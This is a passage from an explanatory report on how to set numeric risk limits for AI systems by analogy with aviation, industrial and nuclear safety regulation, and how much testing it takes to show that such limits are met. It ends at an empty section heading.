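CVaR at α = 0.999999 remains at 10 billion dollars, because the worst one day in a million includes both defects in full. The benefit appears only further into the tail, where CVaR at α = 0.99999999 falls from 1 trillion to 500 billion dollars.

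A second model helps more if it must approve the first model's destructive commands. With a β of 10%, the chance that both models have the defect on the same day is about 1 in a billion. The expected loss, the chance of a disaster and the CVaR at α = 0.999999 all fall by a factor of ten.

Both arrangements have drawbacks. A second model needs extra computing for every command it checks, and it will sometimes block legitimate ones. The second supplier's model may be worse than the first. If it fails ten times as often, splitting the traffic equally makes the average loss 5.5 times as large. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it is more complex and leads to maintenance mistakes.

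For the most damaging actions, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend a check that does not rely on a learned model, along with models from different suppliers. A payment server that rejects transfers above 200 dollars shares no training data or weights with the agent it restrains. It can still receive the same wrong data or enforce an incorrect rule. But where an operator can express the limit as a fixed rule, that rule is likely to be a better second check than another language model.

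## How do other industries set limits, and can an AI limit be derived the same way?

American aviation regulators require that, with very few exceptions, no single failure in an airliner can cause a catastrophe. They also limit each kind of catastrophic failure to an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability for AI, an idea they took from aviation. Other industries set their limits by different methods, some of which are easier to apply to AI than others.

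### Aviation's one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces the figure in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft manufacturers. British regulators worked it out from the 1960s onwards, beginning with the supersonic airliner Concorde:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that about 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. All the systems together could therefore cause at most 1 severe accident per 10 million hours.
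3. They found it impractical to add up every hazard on an aircraft, so they assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls. An equal share for each is 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The third step is the weakest. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, says in its account of the European rules that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each only just met its limit, together they would cause 1 accident per million hours, the same rate the calculation started with for all causes combined.

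The FAA sets a separate limit for each level of severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

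Aviation's risk measure is the probability of failure per flight hour, with a separate cap for each severity class. Accident statistics can also use flights or departures, but the International Federation of Airworthiness considers time the measure that relates best to people's lives. Like a limit per query, a limit per flight hour lets the yearly number of accidents grow with traffic.

The FAA does not treat these numbers as sufficient. A failure condition whose calculated probability meets the one-in-a-billion limit still breaks the rule if experience shows that it can happen. The numbers also apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as parts that wear out. Complex systems can have too many states to test exhaustively, so manufacturers may instead follow a development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases. For emergency evacuation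 equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests, because nobody can determine the probabilities of the many ways an evacuation could unfold. The FAA also considers it currently infeasible to assign probabilities to errors by pilots and mechanics.

A language model's mistakes are more like these exceptions than like worn-out parts. A model that gives a dangerous answer is usually working just as it did when training ended, and whether it gives that answer depends on what a person asks.

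### A limit on the safeguard

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic control systems, sets its limits on safeguards, such as a valve that shuts automatically when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a safeguard has to act no more than once a year, its level depends on the probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or works continuously, its level depends on its hourly rate of dangerous failures.

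| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The measure is again a probability of failure, but the unit of exposure is either one demand on the safeguard or one hour of operation. An engineer finds the level needed by dividing the tolerable frequency of accidents by the frequency of demands. Suppose an agent issues a command that would destroy a database once every two years, and its operator can tolerate one destroyed database in 1,000 years. The check that blocks such commands may then fail on at most 1 demand in 500, which falls within SIL 2.

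This approach suits AI fairly well, because the operator can put the strict limit on a simple device such as a payment server, which engineers know how to analyse. But the operator still has to know how often the model will trigger the safeguard. If an update made the agent issue the destructive command twice as often, the operator would lose databases twice as often, even though the check would still fail on 1 demand in 500.

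A safeguard's level also does not determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In Britain, organisations are legally required to reduce risks to people to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP), according to The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009).

### Two bounds and a duty between them

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) combines that duty with numerical thresholds for one person's risk of death in one year. Its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) takes them from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a document by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for a member of the public, as is a risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker. For both, a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

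According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a risk between these bounds is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Near the upper bound, according to the consultancy Risktec, an operator can refuse an improvement only if it is impracticable or if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year. A filter that halved this risk for 40 years would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth 2 million pounds, the filter is worth 400,000 pounds. The operator would clearly have to install it if it cost 300,000 pounds, but clearly not if it cost 10 million. If it cost 600,000 pounds, the answer would depend on what counts as gross disproportion.

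The British system therefore uses two risk measures. The upper bound caps the probability of death, and below it the operator compares costs with the expected harm. This comparison gives a developer a reason to keep improving a system that already meets the cap, which a cap alone would not. The cap rules out exposing a few people to a very high risk, which expected cost alone could justify if the benefits to others were large enough.

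The bounds are somewhat flexible. ONR says the framework has no legal status. A plant above the upper bound may sometimes keep running if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk quickly and has a plan to do so later. Below the lower bound, inspectors should stop asking for improvements. ONR's consultation document (2026) replaces the lower bound's old name, "basic safety objective", with "regulatory focus level" to make clear that it is not a target for operators.

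The rules may soon change. In 2025 a UK government taskforce proposed replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The government has told Parliament that it will ask an independent panel to review the framework. ONR intends to update its numbers after the panel reports, but it planned to publish the rest of the new principles in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

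ONR also guards against the misuse of yearly averages. A two-week repair might expose someone to risk at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year. Averaged over the year, the added risk is about 1 in 26,000, well below the upper bound. ONR does not accept a justification based only on short duration or only on averaging. An AI developer that switched off a safeguard for two weeks could make the same argument, so a yearly limit for AI would need a similar rule.

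### Limits on large accidents

A limit on each person's risk does not control the size of accidents. If 1,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, one might die every ten years, or all might die together once in 10,000 years. ONR therefore has a separate limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people. For each site, a yearly probability of such an accident above 1 in 100,000 is unacceptable, and inspectors stop asking for improvements once the probability is below 1 in 10 million.

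Other regulators draw a line that covers every size of accident. An F-N curve shows how many times a year, on average, a system causes an accident that kills N or more people. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, write the limit on that frequency as:

C(N) = L / N^a

L is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with slope −a, and a system complies if its whole curve stays on or below the line. The measure is the extreme case of capping the probability of each severity class separately, with one class for every number of deaths. The unit of exposure is a year of operating the system.

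The slope determines how much more a regulator objects to large accidents than to small ones. The table shows the average deaths per year from a system that is at the limit and whose accidents all kill exactly N people. It uses an invented L of 1 in 100 per year.

| N | Limit with slope −1 | Deaths per year | Limit with slope −2 | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
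| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 |

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that with a slope of −1, such a system causes the same average number of deaths at every point on the line. The regulator treats one accident that kills 100 people as equal to ten accidents that kill 10 each. With a slope of −2, the regulator treats the accident that kills 100 as equal to 100 accidents that kill 10 each, or 1,000 deaths in total. One argument for the steeper line is that a large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. But the steeper line also permits many more deaths in small accidents than in large ones, although each victim loses just as much.

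The slope matters most when one system can cause accidents of every size. The system's average deaths per year equal the sum, over all N, of the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. If its curve follows the line with slope −1, the average is 0.075 deaths when the largest accident kills 1,000 people and 0.23 when it kills everyone on Earth. This line limits the average much more tightly than a single cap for all accidents above 1,000 deaths, which lets the average vary by a factor of 8 million. With a slope of −2, the average never exceeds 0.017, however many people the largest accident kills.

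Extending a line drawn for industrial accidents to a global catastrophe produces extreme numbers. ONR's upper bound of 1 in 100,000 per year for 100 deaths would become 1 in 8 trillion per year for 8 billion deaths with a slope of −1, and about 1 in 640 quintillion per year with a slope of −2. Nobody could show that any technology meets the second figure, and anyone who extends the line that far has to justify the slope instead of just adopting the one used for industrial accidents.

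### Two unacceptable systems can pass together

F-N lines also have a logical flaw. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, show that they can lead to inconsistent decisions. Whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line:

v = maximum over N of F(N) / C(N)

A system is tolerable if v is at most 1. Evans and Høj give an example with the limit line C(N) = 1/N. One system has an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years, and another has one that kills 100 people every 100 years. Each has a v of 1, so each is just tolerable. If a regulator judges them together, the fair limit is the sum of the two lines, 2/N. Accidents that kill 10 or more people then have a combined frequency of 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 per year, against a limit of 0.2. The combined v is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55, so the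 pair appears to be well within the limit even though neither system has changed.

The same flaw can reverse a decision. If both systems had accidents 1.5 times as often, each would have a v of 1.5 and fail, but together they would have a v of about 0.83 and pass. A developer with two AI models that each exceed the limit could register them as one product and comply.

Comparing a system's curve with the line also measures only the curve's worst point. Both systems above kill one person a year on average. A system whose curve followed the whole line up to 1,000 deaths would also have a v of 1, but it would kill about 7.5 people a year.

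Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, which is the average harm after giving each accident a weight. Averages add up, so two systems that each exceed their limit on average harm also exceed the combined limit when judged together. A regulator can express an aversion to large accidents by making the weights grow faster than the number of deaths. Using expected disutility solves the inconsistency, but it brings back the problem that an average can depend almost entirely on rare events when losses have a heavy tail.

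A regulator can still safely use F-N lines to divide a total among systems, because if each system stays below its own line, the combined curve stays below the sum of the lines. The flaw arises in the other direction, and the regulator can avoid it by fixing each system's line before the developer decides how to group its products.

### Error budgets

Software companies set limits on everyday failures. A team that runs a website might promise that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. The other 0.1% is its error budget, which allows 1,000 failures in 1 million requests. If the team uses up the budget early, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability, but if plenty is left, it can release faster. The risk measure is the average failure rate, and the unit of exposure is the request or sometimes the minute. Measured in minutes, the same target allows about 43 minutes of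 downtime in 30 days.

An error budget works well when failures are frequent, minor and easy to repair, because the team learns within hours whether it is exceeding the budget. It makes no sense for a catastrophe, because a single event would use up the whole budget and there may be no chance to improve afterward.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, adapts the idea to AI by giving each use a failure budget per 1,000 requests. The budget is 1 for decisions such as medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. Failures count according to severity, from 0.5 for a low-severity failure to 3 for a critical one. In Bajaj's example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure, which counts as 3, and one high-severity failure, which counts as 2. That makes 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of its budget. (Bajaj's table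 gives 50%, which does not match the paper's own formula.)

The severity weights are far too close together to account for serious harm. One critical failure counts the same as six low-severity ones, and a medical triage system could have 33 critical failures in 100,000 requests without exceeding its budget. The budget also counts only failures that someone notices. Bajaj found that operators' monitoring did not detect 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents. A team with poor monitoring would therefore appear to have more of its budget left.

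### Deriving an AI limit from the top down

A regulator could still take aviation's basic method, which is to start from a total and divide it. In the following calculation, every number is an illustration rather than a recommendation:

1. Society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI causes a catastrophe.
2. Five developers share this equally, so each may have a 1 in 50,000 chance per year.
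3. Each developer's models answer 10¹² queries a year, or about 2.7 billion a day. The limit is therefore 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ catastrophes per query.
4. If one failure in a million leads to a catastrophe, the limit on failures is a million times looser, at 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per query, or 1 in 50 billion.

At that rate, each developer would have about 20 failures of the relevant kind a year. System B, which destroys a database once in 100 million queries, fails 500 times as often as such a limit would allow, although most destroyed databases would not lead to anything like a catastrophe.

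The first number depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If it meant the death of everyone, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would put each person's risk of death from this source alone at Britain's upper limit for the public, and the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. If it meant an accident that kills 100 people, the same total chance would be ten times the most that ONR tolerates from a single nuclear site. Over a century, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 also adds up to about 1%. Setting the number is a value judgement that belongs to a public body with the authority to make it.

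The fourth number, the chance that harm follows a failure, has the least evidence behind it. It is the second factor in Srivastava's chain, and the limit is inversely proportional to it. If one failure in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per query. If one in a billion did, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, which System B would meet. A regulator who is unsure of this chance by a factor of a million is therefore equally unsure of the limit.

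Step 3 also does not account for common-cause failures. Suppose a shared defect has a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing in a given year, and when it does, every query for one day could cause the catastrophe. The developer meets its yearly limit exactly, but a query chosen at random from the year has about a 1 in 18 million chance of being affected by the defect, which is billions of times the per-query limit. The yearly limit for each developer is therefore the one to enforce, and the per-query figure is useful mainly as a rough guide for engineers.

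The way aviation divided its total suggests a better third step. The British regulators divided it among failure conditions, not among the aircraft's individual actions. An AI regulator could similarly divide each developer's limit of 1 in 50,000 per year among, for example, 20 routes to catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Each route would get a limit of 1 in a million per year. Engineers could then study the steps and safeguards along each route, which would be more informative than setting a tiny limit for every user request. The list of routes would be as arbitrary as aviation's 100 conditions, at least at first.

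The division also has to allow for changes in the number of developers. If a sixth developer received the same share as the other five, the total would rise to 1.2 in 10,000, so the regulator would have to reduce everyone's share or keep some of the total in reserve.

### How each risk measure divides

Expected cost is the easiest measure to divide among developers, because their average losses add up to the total average loss even if they all fail on the same day. A permitted average loss of 10 billion dollars a year could become five limits of 2 billion, or one of 6 billion and four of 1 billion.

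For probabilities, the regulator can rely on the union bound: the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If the developers' failures are independent, the bound is nearly exact, since five chances of 1 in 50,000 combine to 99.996% of the permitted total. If their models share every defect and always fail together, the chance of a catastrophe is only a fifth of the permitted total, though the catastrophe may be larger.

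Dividing a probability limit among developers does not stop smaller losses from adding up. Suppose each of five developers must keep the chance of a loss above $1 billion below 1 in 50,000. If all five lose $900 million in the same year, society loses $4.5 billion even though no developer's loss exceeded the $1 billion threshold.

CVaR does count such losses. It is also subadditive, so the CVaR of the total loss is at most the sum of the developers' CVaRs, provided they all use the same tail level and period. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss. Each has a 99% CVaR of $10 billion, and the sum is $50 billion. If the losses are independent, the combined CVaR is only about $11 billion, because two developers rarely fail in the same year. If one defect causes all five to fail together, the combined CVaR is $50 billion. Giving each developer a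 fifth of the total limit is therefore safe, but can be more than four times too strict. Because language models share many mistakes, a regulator should be slow to relax that limit.

A limit on the worst case cannot always be divided in this way. A regulator can divide a cap on payments among agents if a payment server enforces each share. But if any one of five developers could cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, each developer's worst case is the same as that of all five together. The regulator cannot hold each developer to a fifth of that outcome and can only require each to rule it out.

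### A risk budget inside one system

The same division can continue inside a single AI system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a framework for monitoring AI systems in use, define a system's risk R as its expected harm over a stated period. They split it among the system's datasets (D), hardware (H) and models (M), and give each part a budget B:

R ≈ R_D + R_H + R_M, with R_D ≤ B_D, R_H ≤ B_H and R_M ≤ B_M

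If every part of a system stays within its risk budget, the total does too, but one part can exceed its budget while the total stays within the limit. Suppose the budgets are 2, 3 and 5, and the models have the budget of 5. If the actual risks are 1, 1 and 6, the total is 8, below the permitted 10, but the operator still has to act because the models exceed their share.

The risks change over time, so Banerjee and Raju add a chance constraint, which requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that every part stays within its budget at each of the next T steps. The framework therefore caps the probability that an expected cost is too high. The size of a rare disaster affects this limit only through the expected cost.

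CENTRY cannot observe any of the three risks directly. A monitoring program predicts how the AI system and its surroundings will interact, compares the prediction with what happens, and infers which part probably explains the difference. It can then restrict the data, computing power or model the system uses. The true risks are guaranteed to stay within budget only if the program's estimates of violations are well calibrated and it has an effective intervention available.

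Those conditions are hard to meet. Banerjee and Raju support the framework with proofs and an illustrative example, and they do not claim that behaviour alone reveals how much risk comes from each part. A dangerous answer may require both a dangerous document in the training data and a model able to use it, in which case any division of the risk between them is a convention. An aviation investigator can tell failure conditions apart after an accident because they are separate events. CENTRY's three parts also leave out users, tools and other AI systems, though Banerjee and Raju note that one could add them. The budgets may still help an operator notice a change, but they are a weak basis for a legal limit.

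### Where the analogy with aviation breaks down

Aviation's calculation began with a record of accidents, and decades of flying have since tested the result. The FAA keeps the Concorde figures because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. The AI calculation starts from a chosen number, and we have no record of AI catastrophes to use in correcting it.

Nuclear engineers estimate the frequency of accidents that have never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other safeguards, a method called probabilistic safety analysis. Even without past catastrophes, AI engineers could do the same with a list of the routes to catastrophe and a failure rate for each safeguard. Both the list and the failure rates are still inadequate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain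 immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. CENTRY would draw partly on incidents with known causes, and Banerjee and Raju note that existing databases contain too few incidents from the Global South.

The uses of an AI system also change faster than those of an aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer shows that its systems work across the conditions in the flight manual, and even a simple modification requires a review of the safety assessment. Users give a chatbot tasks that its developer never considered, and giving the chatbot a new tool can turn a harmless wrong answer into a harmful action. The chance that a failure leads to catastrophe could then rise a thousandfold while the failure rate stays the same.

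Attackers are the greatest difficulty in deriving an AI limit this way. A model's failure rate, unlike a pump's, depends on how many people want it to fail. In the illustration, each developer is allowed about 20 failures a year among 10¹² queries. An attacker with a prompt that works half the time would cause that many in about 40 attempts. Those failures would also be far more likely than one in a million to lead to a catastrophe, because the attacker would be trying to cause one.

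No practical test could directly confirm a rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the top-down figure is more useful for showing how demanding a goal is than for licensing a model. The rules that aviation and nuclear regulators use when they cannot trust a probability are easier to apply to AI. ONR lets its inspectors focus on the hazard itself when the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain. An AI regulator could adapt the FAA's rule on single failures and require that no single model output be able to cause a catastrophe unless an independent safeguard also fails. A developer could check this by tracing what each output can affect, without knowing how often the model fails.

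## How much testing does it take to show that a limit is met?

Even limits far looser than 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ catastrophes per query can be too strict to confirm by testing, because the number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate being ruled out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each query with probability p, and a tester runs n independent queries. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when:

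n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n queries without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 3. To show that System B destroys a database no more than once in 100 million queries, a tester needs about 300 million queries without a failure.

The table applies the rule to limits from earlier examples and assumes that the tester can run 1,000 queries a second.

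| Limit on failures per query | Clean queries needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 36 billion | 110 billion | 3.4 years |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.8 million years |

A developer with enough computing power could run System B's test in days. But someone also has to check every result, and an agent that manages databases needs realistic databases to work on.

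### Confidence is separate from the failure rate

The 95% describes the test, and means that a system whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. A regulator has to choose this figure as well as the limit. At 99% confidence the tester needs about 4.6/p clean queries, and at 50% only about 0.7/p. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of how far driverless cars must be driven to show that they are safe, notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components.

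A strict test can also reject good systems. If System B fails at exactly the permitted rate, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million queries without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1/28 of the limit. A longer test that allows some failures rejects fewer good systems. With 1.7 billion queries and up to 10 failures allowed, the confidence is still 95%, but a system with half the permitted failure rate passes 77% of the time, compared with 22% in the zero-failure test.

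For the same reason, a measured rate that meets the limit is not enough to show that the limit is met. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. A person would review the cases in which an agent was least confident, and the combined success rate had to be at least 76%. The researchers used half the cases to decide how much to review and the other half to test the result. With the agent GLM-5.2, the estimated success rate was 76.2%, but the 95% lower bound was 72.5%, so the arrangement failed. These figures assume that reviewers get 90% of their cases right.

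Retesting weakens the evidence too. Suppose a developer submits 14 versions of a system, each with a failure rate just above the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so there is about an even chance that at least one passes. Chatrath and colleagues require new test cases after any change, which stops a developer from tuning the system to known cases, but each new version still has another chance to pass by luck. A regulator could keep the chance of a lucky pass across all 14 attempts at 5% by requiring about 5.6/p queries without a failure in each attempt, slightly less than twice the usual number.

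### Ultra-low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft computer that is allowed to fail with probability 1 in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years.

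They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from the bugs testers have already found and fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why finding and fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it helps less. After 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the system's current average time between failures. After 130 failures, the ratio was about 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and a tester can rule that out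 only by running the program for a long time again. This is probably a bigger problem for language models, because retraining a model to stop one failure can change its answers to unrelated questions.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a computer receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this case than flight computers are, since a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel.

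Combining several less reliable programs may not avoid the need for a long test, because their joint failures can be too rare to show up in a shorter one. Suppose three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and the system fails only if two fail together. If the failures are independent, this happens about three times in 10 billion hours. If the programs share a weakness, it might happen once in 10 million hours, over 300 times as often. Even with that weakness, a 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, so the tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the programs fail independently. A developer who relies on one AI system to check another has the same problem.

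### What prior evidence can add

A tester usually knows something about a system before the test, such as how its developers built it and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results. Suppose the tester thinks that either System B practically never fails or it fails at some rate r above the limit of 1 in 100 million. If d is the prior probability that it breaks the limit, then after n clean queries:

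odds that B breaks the limit = d/(1 − d) × e^(−nr)

If r is just above the limit, a tester who starts with even odds needs about 290 million queries without a failure to become 95% sure that B meets the limit. This is close to the number given by the rule of three. A tester who starts out 90% sure needs only 75 million. If the only alternative is a badly faulty system that fails once in a million queries, this second tester needs only 750,000.

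The saving is real, but someone has to justify the 90% and the list of alternatives. Strigini (2025) recalled in a workshop talk that Littlewood asked in the 1980s how Airbus's claimed failure probability of 1 in a billion for fly-by-wire control had turned from a requirement into a fact. Strigini thinks that writing the argument as a formal calculation shows which evidence is missing and usually leads to a more modest claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that combining several kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the strictest requirements.

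Prior evidence is likely to help more with a payment server that enforces a few fixed rules than with a language model. Engineers can inspect the server's rules, but a new model's behavior may differ from the previous one's in unexpected ways.

### The example of driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

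Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a failure rate to within 20%, a tester has to see about 96 failures ((1.96/0.2)²). For a car as safe as a human driver, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. By the same formula, System A, the shopping assistant that fails once in 1,000 queries, needs 96,000 test queries, and System B needs 9.6 billion.

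More frequent harms are much easier to test for. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system meets a limit set at that rate.

The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. At the same speed, 2,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about seven and a half months. But a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Strigini stressed this condition when defending the result in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Derek Jones (2025). If a software update changes how the cars drive, the miles driven before the update are weaker evidence.

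### Making failures more common on purpose

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. The tester takes answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often. Each answer gets a weight, called the likelihood ratio:

weight = P(original model gives this answer) / P(altered version gives this answer)

The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failed answers divided by the number of answers sampled.

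Suppose the original model fails on 1 answer in 10,000 and the altered version fails on half. If every failed answer has the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered version contains about 500 failures with a total weight of 0.1, and dividing that by 1,000 gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would have a 90% chance of containing no failures.

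Angell and colleagues tried this with the five models and 313 harmful requests described earlier. The requests used no tricks to get past the models' safeguards. With 1,000 weighted samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. In a second experiment, they used 20 leading questions to measure how often two of the models made things up, and another 20 to measure how often those models flattered the user. Weighted sampling needed about a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling in this experiment, and its advantage was greatest when failures were rarest.

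The ordinary samples also produced the figures given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table adds the other three models.

| Model | Queries answered harmfully, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

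The number of samples also affected the ranking. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more queries. A buyer comparing the two models could therefore favor either one, depending on how many samples the tester took.

The agreement between the two methods is good evidence only for failures common enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary samples, because Angell and colleagues left out queries that produced no harmful answers in those samples. At a measured rate of 1 in 1,000, the samples contain ten failures, and the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling could not check.

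The altered version might also rarely give some kind of harmful answer that the original gives. The estimate would then usually be too low, and nothing in the sample would show this. Importance sampling therefore gives an estimate rather than a proven bound like BEAVER's, so a strict limit needs some allowance for this error.

As Angell and colleagues apply it, the method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor needs the developer's cooperation. It measures the risk of one query at a time, and extending the results to untested queries requires another method, such as Gumbel-tail forecasting. A twentyfold reduction would bring System B's test from 300 million queries down to 15 million, but the experiments did not include agents.

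### Certifying a system against a public limit

Levy and Perl want a statistical test to decide whether a system meets the limit that a public authority has set. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise:

1. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare.
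2. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses the normal curve to calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause a mistake.
4. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The third step needs far fewer tests because it assumes that scores follow the normal curve even far from the average, where the tester has almost no data. If a mistake requires a score six standard deviations above the average, the curve gives a probability of about 1 in a billion, even if the tester has tried only 1,000 copies. But suppose a rare angle of glare, present in one copy in 10,000, always makes the system fail. There is a 90% chance that the sample contains no such copy, and the tester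 would then certify a failure rate about 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow weakness of this kind could lead testers to certify an unsafe system.

The margin of error in the fourth step has the opposite problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions but is very loose for rare failures. For a permitted probability of 1 in a billion and 99% confidence, the margin alone would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. The rule of three, adjusted to 99% confidence, would require 4.6 billion tests without a failure. The limit in the example is also per hour of operation, while the test measures failures per altered image, so a regulator would need to convert one into the other.

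Language models fit the scheme less well than image classifiers. When testers imitate typing errors by changing single characters, the scores often fail the check for a normal distribution, even after the transformation. The estimates can still be close. In one comparison, the estimated shares of correct results were 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true shares were 94.61% and 93.84%. The larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is small for a system that fails about 5% of the time, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of 1 in a billion.

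When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the certified range of inputs or checking every possible input, which is feasible only for very small ranges. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the tested range or deliberate attacks. Setting the limit publicly before the test is still a good idea, and a regulator could combine it with the rule of three, which does not require normally distributed scores.

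### How much data each risk measure needs

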